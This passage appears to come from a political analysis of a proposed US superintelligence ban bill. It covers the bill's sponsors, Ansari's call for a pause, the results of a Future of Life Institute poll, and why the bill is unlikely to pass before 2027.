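The bill had little formal support while Republicans controlled Congress. Forkast reported in early September that it had no cosponsors, though Sanders had not yet introduced it. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, then joined Casar as an original sponsor in the House. On November 4, the day after Democrats won both chambers, she wrote on X that their top priorities "on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of the industry, and a ban on superintelligence.

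Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, rightly notes that these are three different requests. A Democrat could vote for regulation without a pause, or for a pause without a permanent ban. Voters may also prefer to separate them. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that in the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll, 30 percent of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 percent would allow it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. A permanent ban matches the first group's view, but the second might prefer a ban that Congress could lift after a successful test.

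Later in November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Ansari asked in response how many more engineers would have to warn Congress, and said action "can't wait until 2027". Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently said Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

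Congress is very unlikely to pass a ban before 2027, because Republicans keep control until January. The Senate bill has been in the Commerce Committee and the House bill in the Oversight Committee since September, and both will expire when this Congress ends. If Sanders and Casar reintroduce them, they could face a filibuster and a veto, as Trahan's bill could. Sanders and Casar have not yet shown that even most Democrats would vote for a ban.
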